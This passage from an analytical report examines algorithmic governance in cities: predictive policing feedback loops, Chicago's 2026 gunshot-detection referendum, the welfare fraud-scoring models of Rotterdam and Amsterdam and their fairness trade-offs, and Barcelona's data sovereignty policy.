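Much of the worry about feedback loops goes back to a 2016 study by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac. They took the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading forecasting product, and ran it on Oakland's records of drug crime. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods, where officers had already been making drug arrests. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When the researchers assumed that police would find more crime wherever the software sent them,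 its forecasts for those places rose further.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not using the software. PredPol said it did not forecast drug crime because arrests for it depend so heavily on where police go. A later randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days with algorithmic patrols to days with patrols chosen by analysts. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests, though some of the researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial could also have missed a bias that both methods shared.

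The simulation belongs to an earlier generation of policing software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business, including some of the best-known forecasting technology.

### Jefferson and the referendum

The geographer Brian Jefferson's *Digitize and Punish* (2020) places such tools in a longer history, mainly through Chicago and New York. Jefferson argues that since the 1960s police computing has extended the reach of prisons into poor Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Databases and crime maps let the state track far more people than it could lock up, and each new system makes treating these areas as criminal look like a conclusion drawn from data. Jefferson is more interested in how machines sort neighbourhoods than in how they sort people, the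 concern of the face-recognition critics Browne and Benjamin.

The inspector general's stop reports fit this account well. After patting down the man who had sworn at them, officers looked him up in CLEAR, the police database that Jefferson examines, and found nothing against him, but the stop still added him to the department's records. Chicago also once kept a list that scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. In 2016 the research organisation RAND found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

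Jefferson's argument is harder to reconcile with what residents want. On 3 November 2026 Chicago's ballot included a non-binding question on whether the city should restart gunshot detection. Hecke (2026), in *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*, reports that just over 72 per cent voted yes. That was about 447,000 people, 128,000 more than elected Johnson in 2023.

The question's wording helped. It described a technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected", which assumes that the system works, and it didn't mention cost, false alarms or police stops. Advisory questions also seem to do well in Chicago. *Here's How Chicago Voted On Millionaires Tax, Public Fairgrounds And Other Referendums* (Myers, 2026) reports that every measure on the ballot passed by a wide margin. Even so, the wording doesn't fully account for a lead of more than 40 points.

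SoundThinking had already paid for a poll, Change Research's *Chicago Survey on Gun Violence and Gunshot Detection Technology* (2026), which questioned 616 likely voters recruited through Facebook, Instagram and text messages. The company explains in *What Chicago Voters Think About Gunshot Detection, and Why We Asked* that it chose Chicago because it is the most politically contested market for its product. The referendum is much better evidence than a commercially sponsored survey.

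The published results are for the whole city, but the people who matter most to Jefferson's argument lived under the sensors. They may have voted differently from everybody else, but a majority of them could have voted against only if the two groups differed very widely. For example, if the 12 districts cast 40 per cent of the votes and divided evenly, the rest of the city would have had to vote about 87 per cent in favour.

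Their elected representatives' votes are another clue. In May 2024 the city council voted 34 to 14 to let each ward decide whether to keep ShotSpotter, and the Chicago Crusader reported that 11 Black aldermen were in favour, citing fears about summer shootings. South Side Weekly reported that the ordinance would also have made police collect data on the system's accuracy, alerts without a matching 911 call, and the casings, weapons and arrests that resulted. Johnson said the vote would not change his decision.

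Residents can support the technology without approving of everything police do with it. A parent on the West Side may want an ambulance to come quickly when somebody is shot and also object when officers frisk her son because of the area's alert count. Voters could choose only between gunshot detection and nothing, with no option to spend the money on something else or to bar police from using alerts to justify stops. Jefferson could fairly say that people who have had mostly police to rely on will vote for better police equipment. But most voters in these neighbourhoods probably want the sensors back, and critics who claim to speak for them have to account for that.

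Johnson had a mandate too, since he had campaigned on ending the contract. The claim that residents have no say fits Chicago badly, because they have had a say at least twice and gave conflicting answers.

### After the vote

The city had been looking for a replacement for more than a year before the referendum. It invited nine companies to submit proposals, and by November 2025 officials had sent a recommendation to the chief procurement officer, but no contract followed. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026) reports that in June the mayor's allies on the council questioned whether the city needed any gunshot detection. In late October, as aldermen prepared to force the issue, the procurement officer announced a separate pilot in six districts that used to have ShotSpotter. The interim police superintendent told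 a budget hearing that he knew little about the pilot.

On 18 November the council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Joanie Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026). An explanation alone would meet the mid-December deadline. The city has also been changing its plans for the pilot, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Chicagoans elect a mayor on 23 February 2027, so the next administration may have to make the decision.

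Detroit's council faced the same choice in June 2026 and voted five to four to renew its ShotSpotter contract, despite objections to the $2.1 million cost and the effect on privacy (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Chicago's pilot could give councils better evidence than Detroit's council had, but only if the city records the data specified in the 2024 ordinance and tests the system with fireworks as well as guns.

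## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: scoring people who claim welfare

A welfare office already has data on the people it pays, because they must hand over details of their income, home and relationships to get the money, whereas Chicago had to mount microphones on rooftops to get its data. In the Netherlands, city governments pay the basic benefit for people with too little income or savings to live on, and they must check that recipients are entitled to it. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both tried using machine learning to choose whom to check. Rotterdam used a model on real claimants for about four years. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model and gave up after a pilot.

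The check itself harms claimants who have done nothing wrong. Officials may ask for bank statements, call the person to a meeting or visit their home, where investigators reportedly go through the laundry and count toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two in Rotterdam. The city investigated her repeatedly and found nothing, and she told reporters that the investigations had damaged her physical and mental health.

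### What Rotterdam's model did

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries to find out how such systems work. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam released its code and, after long negotiations, its model. The city refused to release the training data, but later accidentally included it in the source code of a web page of charts.

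Rotterdam had built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it on about 30,000 recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* sets out the method:

1. The city collected records of people it had already investigated, with a label showing whether investigators had found a breach of the rules.
2. It gave the software 315 inputs for each person. They included age, sex, district, language skills, the length of the person's relationships and caseworkers' comments on matters such as appearance.
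3. The software built a decision tree, a chain of up to nine questions (such as whether the person is a woman) that ends in a number.
4. It built a second tree to correct the errors of the first, then a third, and continued until it had 500.
5. For each current recipient, it added up the numbers from all the trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The city ranked everybody by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. In an average year it investigated about 1,000 people from the top of the list. An official then decided whether each person's benefit was correct.

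The labels were a poor guide to fraud because they covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. They also came from an unrepresentative sample. The city had picked some people at random but investigated others because of anonymous tips or in themed campaigns, which could target, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of those checked at random. Training on such a sample risks a feedback loop like Chicago's.

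The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most influential input by a wide margin, and younger people scored higher.

### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse never received the labels, but it could experiment with the model. The reporters made two copies of the training records, changed everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and left the remaining inputs alone. They then ran the model on both copies, so any difference in the scores came from sex alone. They did the same for the other inputs and also compared the groups as they appeared in the real records.

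Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top tenth. When the reporters changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth as people with good Dutch. Age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56.

In the real records, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the reporters gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other facts that tend to go with having children. Combinations of traits had much larger effects. A migrant mother with money problems was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man without them.

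This method shows how the model used a trait, but not whether the trait predicted broken rules. People who read Dutch badly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms. If so, the pattern was real, and the city could have responded with clearer forms or help in other languages. Some of the altered records also described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a toddler. Rotterdam rebuilt the model every year, so the results strictly apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

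Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have foreseen the bias by reading its list of inputs in light of the history of Dutch welfare policy, which had long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. They point out that hardly any inputs concerned what a person had done. Some recorded good reasons for not working, such as illness.

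A city can read a model's list of inputs with little effort before the model affects anyone. But the list doesn't show which way an input pushes the score. Being single had little effect in Lighthouse's tests, and Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, which few readers of the list would have guessed.

Even an official description of the inputs can be wrong. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model did not process age or health status. But the list of inputs that Rotterdam's responsible alderman published in 2021, which van Schie and colleagues analysed, ranks age as the most important and includes psychological and physical problems.

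### How much better than chance

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. Random checks found a breach in about 21 per cent of cases, so 1,000 of them would find about 210. If the evaluation meant that the model finds 50 per cent more breaches, 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find about 315, and the other 685 people would be investigated for nothing.

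Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom Lighthouse consulted, called the model's performance curve "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since the model finds 315 cases instead of 210, but it is fair to ask whether the gain justified processing 315 facts about each claimant. The city's privacy assessment, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), maintains, however, that between 2018 and 2021 investigations based on the model led to more stopped benefits and repayments than random or themed ones.

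In 2021 the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model. *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms beat older methods, and that claimants could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their selection. It also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, or stand-in, for a trait such as ethnic origin. The city paused the model that year, and the register gives early 2022 as the end of its use. Some accounts, including that of van Schie and colleagues, credit Lighthouse's investigation with ending it, but Lighthouse published in March 2023.

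Rotterdam then worked on a replacement with much stricter rules. It planned to train the new model only on people it had selected at random, and to drop any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more to a protected trait, such as sex or nationality. The people the model selected had to match the whole claimant population, so if 40 per cent of claimants were women, 40 per cent of those selected had to be women. The model had to beat random selection by only 1 per cent.

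The privacy assessment claimed that the model would do so "by definition", since its training data came from random checks. This is a mistake, because random checks make the data representative, but there may still be no useful pattern left after the city removed everything linked to age, sex or origin. The city stopped development because it could not rule out bias through inputs such as language skills. By January 2023 it was choosing people for checks at random.

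### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check was software for screening new welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted the software to do this first screening so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share of them would be justified. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The article is the Pulitzer Center's copy of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

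The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, age and nationality. It also left out postcodes, because they can be proxies for ethnic origin. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that an official can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

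The training data were 3,400 past investigations and had the same weakness as Rotterdam's. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of claimants in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of claimants and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that checking every applicant by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Residents could therefore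 change the design but not decide whether the project should go ahead, and for years their elected representatives had no part in that decision either.

### One model and five measures of fairness

In 2022 Amsterdam tested the first version on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. These rates are easier to compare as numbers of people per 1,000 in each group.

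| Out of 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Rightly flagged | 353 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Had nothing to investigate | 403 | 530 |
| Had something to investigate | 597 | 470 |

These groups contain far more problem cases than a group of ordinary applicants would, so the figures describe how the model behaved but don't predict the city's workload. The figures can be used to calculate several measures of fairness, which give different results about who is treated worse.

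| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of everybody whom the model flags | 53% | 35% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of everybody whom it wrongly flags | 18% | 14% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 44% | 26% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 40% | Dutch |
| Share of people with something to investigate whom it misses | 41% | 56% | Non-Dutch, who escape less often |

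The model was much more likely to flag an honest applicant without Dutch nationality than an honest Dutch one. But among the applicants it flagged, the Dutch ones were more often honest, so by that measure the model was harder on Dutch people.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it rejected the share of flags that are wrong because that measures efficiency. The reasoning is humane, but a model can meet this standard and still flag honest applicants in one group more often than in the other. If the model wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 in both groups, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have a 34 per cent chance of being flagged (137 of 403), and an honest Dutch applicant 26 per cent (137 of 530).

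Every measure except the first also depends on the investigators' judgement of which applicants had something to investigate. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the figure of 597 is too high, and the model was even less fair to them than the table shows.

### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement follows from arithmetic that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true.

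Her identity rearranges the formula from the plate-reader example for the share of alerts that are correct, v = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). For welfare, p is the base rate of people with something to investigate, s the share of them whom the model flags, and v its precision, the share of flags that are right. The false positive rate, f, is the share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags. Solving for f gives

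f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

The right-hand side is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44 per cent, for the non-Dutch group and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26 per cent, for the Dutch group.

If the city changed the model's precision and catch rate for Dutch applicants to match those for non-Dutch applicants, the last two terms would be identical for both groups. The first would still differ because the base rates do, so honest Dutch applicants would face a 26 per cent chance of a flag and honest non-Dutch applicants 44 per cent. Two groups with different base rates can't have the same precision, catch rate and false positive rate unless the model makes no wrong flags or no right ones.

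The identity doesn't support Lighthouse's further claim that the problem is like a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. It prevents the gaps from all closing completely, but they can all narrow at once. For example, a hypothetical second model might flag 450 non-Dutch applicants, 150 of them wrongly, and 360 Dutch applicants, 120 of them wrongly.

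| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Amsterdam's first model | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everybody flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Share of everybody wrongly flagged | 4 | 3 |
| False positive rate | 18 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Share of problem cases missed | 15 | 1 |

However, the hypothetical model predicts better for Dutch applicants than the real one did, with more correct flags and fewer wrong ones. A city that can improve its data or features may therefore do better on every measure, while one that only shifts thresholds or weights is much more likely to trade one kind of unfairness for another, as Amsterdam did.

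### Reweighting and the pilot

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Usually, the weights are set so that problem cases are equally common in both groups. If 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 47 of 100 Western ones were problem cases, the average would be 53.5. Each non-Western problem case would then count as 53.5/60, or 0.89 of a case, and each Western one as 53.5/47, or 1.14. Among cases with no problem, each non-Western case would count as more than one case and each Western one as less than one.

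This worked on the city's chosen measure, with almost the same share of wrong flags in the two groups. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everybody else, which the city had not tested. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

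Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree on the exact months. It was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

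The model's threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because more than half the cases in its training data were problems. This would plausibly explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversal, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, and half the applicants were women, a 22 per cent difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

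The project's managers wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to defend a biased algorithm. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. By 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, had ruled out any further use of AI to assess applications.

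### The caseworkers were biased too

Before the pilot, Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias as well as its model, which was unusual. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by ending the pilot, the city chose to go back to a biased process. As of June 2025, the city had promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times.

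They are right that switching off a biased model doesn't produce fair treatment. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. But this is a weak argument for Smart Check, because in the pilot the model had the same bias as the caseworkers, found problems at about the same rate and sent more people to investigators. It would be a good argument for a model that clearly outperformed the caseworkers.

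A third option is to choose people at random, as Rotterdam now does. A random draw treats every group alike, needs no personal data beyond a list of names, and lets the city estimate how common errors are. But it also means investigating more people who have done nothing wrong. On the earlier estimate for Rotterdam, finding 210 cases would take about 670 investigations with the old model and 1,000 with random checks, so about 330 more innocent people would be investigated. Whether equal treatment justifies those extra investigations is a political question, and Rotterdam has decided, at least for now, that it does.

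### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Dutch courts had ruled on a national system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), before either city stopped scoring welfare claimants. SyRI let public bodies combine records such as those on tax, benefits, housing and debts, and software then picked out people for investigation. Van Schie and colleagues note that the authorities used it only in selected neighbourhoods, often ones with relatively many residents of migrant background. In 2019, Rotterdam's council debated its use in two of the city's districts, Bloemhof and Hillesluis.

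Civil-rights groups and the trade union FNV sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. Its main objection was that the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how it worked. The court saw a risk of discrimination by income or migrant background but did not find that any had occurred.

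A ruling against a system because of its secrecy leaves room for an open one. Smart Check had published features and explainable scores, so it was close to what such a ruling seems to allow. Rotterdam's model used only the city's own records and stayed in use after the judgment. In April 2021 FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a civil-rights coalition, wrote to Rotterdam's council asking it to stop profiling claimants and to help them with their paperwork instead. The EU AI Act treats welfare scoring as high-risk too, so the duties that lawmakers postponed don't yet apply to it.

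Openness would not have prevented the worst Dutch welfare scandal. Over about six years, the national tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The affair became a national scandal in 2019, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The authority chose some of the parents it investigated using a machine-learning model whose inputs included income and whether the parent was a Dutch national, but how much the model contributed remains unclear.

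Much of the damage came after the selection. For a minor error, such as a missing document, the authority could demand back a whole year's allowance or more, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Families fell deep into debt. Even with a perfectly accurate model, the authority would have found parents who had made small mistakes, and the repayment rules would still have pushed them into debt.

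Discrimination does not need machine learning either. Between 2012 and 2023 the agency that pays Dutch student grants decided whom to check with a rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. All three facts look neutral, and anybody could have understood the rule. Yet *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave higher risk scores to students of non-European migrant background, and that this went unnoticed for more than ten years. The government apologised and set aside €61 million in compensation.

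### Eubanks and the digital poorhouse

The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks offers an explanation for why governments aim these tools at the poor. *Automating Inequality* (2018) examines an automated welfare system in Indiana, a scoring system for homeless people in Los Angeles and a model that predicts child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Eubanks calls these systems a "digital poorhouse", after the 19th-century institutions that helped people only if they gave up their privacy and freedom.

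The argument is that a family with money pays privately for childcare, therapy or drug treatment and leaves no trace in government files, while a poor family gets the same help from the state, which records it. A model that searches those files for signs of risk therefore finds them mostly among people who have asked for help. Depending on the state means being scrutinised, and more accurate software would not change that.

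Rotterdam fits this account closely. When a caseworker noted, presumably to help, that somebody seemed to have low self-esteem, the comment became an input to a fraud score. Claimants could not refuse, because they needed the money. The suspicion also looks out of proportion to the amount of fraud. Lighthouse reports that consulting firms, which often sell the software, estimate welfare fraud at close to 5 per cent of benefits spending, while some national auditors' offices put it at 0.2 to 0.4 per cent.

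But Dutch officials scrutinized welfare claimants closely before these models existed, so it is less clear that technology has tightened the scrutiny. In 1984 an official who lived near Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, spied on her and noted visits from a male friend. The welfare office stopped her benefit, and she had to go to court to get it back. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent inspectors to every applicant's home. A model that led to fewer investigations would have been an improvement, and Smart Check's designers had good reasons to try to build one. Governments also have a legitimate interest in checking welfare payments, as they do with tax returns. Eubanks's argument is strongest against the choice of whom to examine so closely. It gives less guidance on how to check benefits, which the state has to do somehow.

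Private suppliers explain only part of the pattern. Accenture helped to build Rotterdam's model. The town of Nissewaard dropped a vendor's welfare algorithm after an outside review found that it gave different results from the same input, ministers told parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). But Amsterdam built its own model, which had much the same problems. Public ownership made them far easier for outsiders to discover, because no company could claim the code as a trade secret.

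De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. That would use the same records to the claimant's advantage. The city has taken a small step towards this. Since July 2025, it has used software to pick out qualifying requests for tax relief from low-income residents so that staff can approve them faster, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. The tool can't help people who don't send in a request.

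## Barcelona: a city tries to own its data

Amsterdam owned its welfare model and still had most of Rotterdam's problems. Barcelona tried public ownership on a much larger scale. From 2016 its government set out to bring the city's data, software and digital infrastructure under public control, a policy known as technological sovereignty.

Barcelona launched its first digital strategy in 2001 and followed the corporate smart-city model after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011 the city government formed alliances with companies such as Cisco, IBM, Telefónica and Accenture, according to *Smart Barcelona* (2024), an assessment of the sovereignty policy. Meanwhile, anger at rising inequality and economic mismanagement brought tens of thousands of protesters into the streets to demand "real democracy". Ada Colau, an activist from that movement, became mayor in 2015. A year later her government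 appointed Francesca Bria, who had coordinated a European project on digital democracy, as the city's first chief technology officer. In *Building Digital Cities from the Ground Up Based Around Data Sovereignty* (2019), Bria presented the policy as a response to a crisis of political representation, so it had a democratic aim as well as an economic one.

### What sovereignty meant in practice

The city never defined the term precisely in its public documents. It worked from a preference for free software (code that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute), open standards, and systems that can exchange data with each other.

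The practical reason was vendor lock-in. *ICT Public Procurement Guide* (Bria, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2017) admitted that proprietary software had already locked the council in to some degree, and proposed using the city's purchasing power to address this. The council spent about €600 million a year on goods and services, nearly a quarter of its budget, and could write its preferences into the contracts. Bria also told Cities Today that open procurement would let the city's 13,000 technology companies compete fairly with large suppliers.

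The sensor platform, Sentilo, gathers readings on noise, temperature, air quality and the flow of people and bicycles along the main roads. It is free software with public code, so Barcelona City Council can invite other cities to adapt it and could hire a new firm to maintain it without buying a new system. But Sentilo began under the earlier government, so the new one can't take credit for it.

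### One contract clause

Bria's favourite example was the city's telecoms contract. In an article reproduced by Architexturez, Bria told a reporter that under the contract "every month Vodafone has to give machine readable data to city hall". Previously the company had kept the data for its own benefit. *Barcelona's Robin Hood of data* (Lewin, 2018) quotes the principle behind the clause, that data is public infrastructure like water or roads.

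The procurement guide and Bain, in *Data sovereignty*, a presentation by a lawyer who worked on the city's policies, show how such a clause gets into a contract:

1. Before inviting bids, officials work out what data the service will produce and consult the city's privacy and data offices.
2. They put the requirement into the tender. As a selection criterion it earns a bidder points, and a company that declines can still win. As a performance condition it binds whoever wins.
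3. The winner runs the service and delivers the data in a format that the city's computers can read.
4. The city adds the data to its own store, where departments can use it, and publishes what privacy law allows.

Whether the policy works depends largely on the choice in the second step. If a city only awards points for sharing data, the cheapest bidder may win without agreeing to share any.

The last step also takes more effort than it seems. Bain warns that a city needs systems that can receive very large amounts of data, and project managers who know what to ask for. Without them, Vodafone could meet its obligation every month and the city would learn nothing from the data.

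Even a binding clause of this kind only guarantees the city a copy of the data. It doesn't stop the company from keeping its own, so the clause alone would not have prevented the loss of control that American towns discovered over their plate-reader data. The city would need a second clause on what the company may keep and what it may do with it. The city also can't simply own data about people, because they have their own legal rights over it. Bain therefore describes the city as a steward or guardian.

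### Decidim and DECODE

Decidim, Catalan for "we decide", is an open-source website where residents propose policies, debate them and vote on them. The city used it to draw up its action plan for 2016 to 2019. Bria said that 40,000 people had taken part, about 2.5 per cent of the population, and that the government had adopted 70 per cent of their proposals. Another version of the claim is that residents' contributions made up 70 per cent of the plan. The two claims differ because a government can accept most proposals and still write most of the plan, especially if people ask for things it already intended to do.

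City officials and activists interviewed for *Smart Barcelona* doubted the depth of this participation and its effect on the digital strategy. They said the strategy took general wishes about technology from the wider plan but didn't involve residents or council staff in deciding how to carry them out. They still considered Decidim itself a success.

DECODE, a research project that the European Union funded, went further and tried to let residents control data directly. The aim, as Bria, Boada and colleagues (2018), in *Government measure concerning ethical management and accountable data*, put it, was for people to decide what to keep private, what to share, with whom and under what conditions. DECODE's *BarcelonaNow* describes two Barcelona trials. One added a more private way of signing petitions to Decidim. The other involved residents affected by pollution and worked roughly like this:

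1. A resident set up a sensor to take environmental readings.
2. Software encrypted the readings, so that someone who obtained the stored data without permission could not read it.
3. The resident chose the terms on which to share them.
4. Others in the community could then use the shared readings without knowing whose they were.

In most of the other cases in this report, a company or an official sets the terms, so this is a reversal. The scheme suits pollution sensors because the person who sets the terms has chosen to install the device, and the readings mainly describe the air or noise in a place. It is much harder to apply to a street camera, which may film forty pedestrians who all have an interest in the same picture and did not install the camera.

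The trials were also far from being a city service. DECODE called its applications prototypes. Its *Creating interactive visualisations to make sense of city data* explains that the project's researchers built their first tools for exploring data with the city's open data because residents' own data was not yet available. *Smart Barcelona* concludes that the city was good at winning European money for such experiments, but that much of what it learned had yet to change how the administration worked.

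### What lasted

That assessment draws on 51 of Bria's public talks and on interviews with ten people, including senior officials, activists and industry experts, about what the city had done. There was a wide gap between the talks and the interviewees' accounts. The interviewees agreed that Bria's team had put the plan together hastily, four months after Bria arrived, and that it largely repackaged projects from the previous government.

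The city's most visible failure was its attempt to drop Microsoft's products, a pledge described in Barcelona City Council's *The right to the (digital) city*. Bria proposed moving the council's computers from Windows to Linux, a free operating system, but met resistance from its 14,000 staff, and the city kept paying to renew its licences. The council also reported putting more than 80 per cent of its new software development budget into free software, but that budget doesn't include licence renewals or the upkeep of old systems. A target for 70 per cent of the city's code to be free software was also hard to meet in the short term, and long contracts from before Bria's time limited what the city could change.

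Some suppliers stayed too. According to The Fast Mode's *Cellnex Telecom, Accenture & ENGIE Implement CityOS, Barcelona's OS*, the city gave a 30-month contract for its new data platform to a venture involving those three companies. Accenture and ENGIE, then called GDF Suez, had both been partners of the previous government. The contract continued the corporate smart city, though on better terms, since the platform was to be open source.

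An activist told the researchers that, despite Bria's tough talk, the city had made agreements only with Big Tech. That is too harsh, given the clauses and Decidim. The researchers' assessment relies on the recollections of ten people, some of them officials who had argued with Bria's office, and it doesn't compare the city's spending on each supplier before and after. It is still more informative than the city's own publicity. Even *Reclaiming data for improved city governance* (Fernandez-Monge, Barns and colleagues, 2024), which Bria co-wrote, acknowledges limits and tensions alongside the successes.

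Calzada and Almirall (2019) asked in *Barcelona’s grassroots-led urban experimentation* whether the policy would outlast that year's elections. Part of it did. Colau remained mayor, but a new technology chief from another party took over, and interviewees said the goals shrank and partnerships with companies grew. But the library of standard data clauses dates from 2020, after Bria had left, and in 2021 the council adopted a strategy for ethical AI, which led to a council protocol for buying and running algorithmic systems.

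Colau lost office in 2023 to the Socialist Jaume Collboni. Calzada and Eizaguirre (2025), in *Digital inclusion and Urban AI*, still counted Decidim, the city's policies on algorithmic transparency, and the Municipal Data Office that Bria's team created as the core of Barcelona's approach. They warn that generative AI could return power to technical experts. Decidim, the data office and the transparency policies have therefore lasted better than the promise to replace large suppliers, perhaps because they required less of the 14,000 people who use the council's computers.

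The ideas also spread. Barcelona, Amsterdam and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in 2018, and more than 50 cities had joined by the time Bain described it in *Learnings from other cities*. Joining commits a city to principles, which is much easier than changing its suppliers. An opinion article in the newspaper Ara welcomed a Catalan government tender for cloud services because the tender gave weight to free software and to the ability to move data elsewhere. It added that public buyers had used such criteria too little, although European law had allowed them since 2014.

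### From the right to the city to a right to AI

Much of the thinking behind the policy goes back to the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre. In *Le droit à la ville* ("The Right to the City", 1968), he argued that the people who live in a city should take part in shaping it and be able to use its spaces for their own purposes, whether or not they own property there. This right goes beyond access to services. The geographer David Harvey, who later described it as a collective right to remake the city, was among the critics Barcelona invited to its public debates on technology.

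The idea is attractive but vague, since it doesn't specify what officials must do. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) tries to make it specific for AI systems that score streets or generate pictures of proposed designs. The "right to AI" in the paper is a set of minimum procedures rather than a right to use AI. These include notice that a system exists, documents that residents can understand, a share in decisions, and a way to have a system paused or withdrawn.

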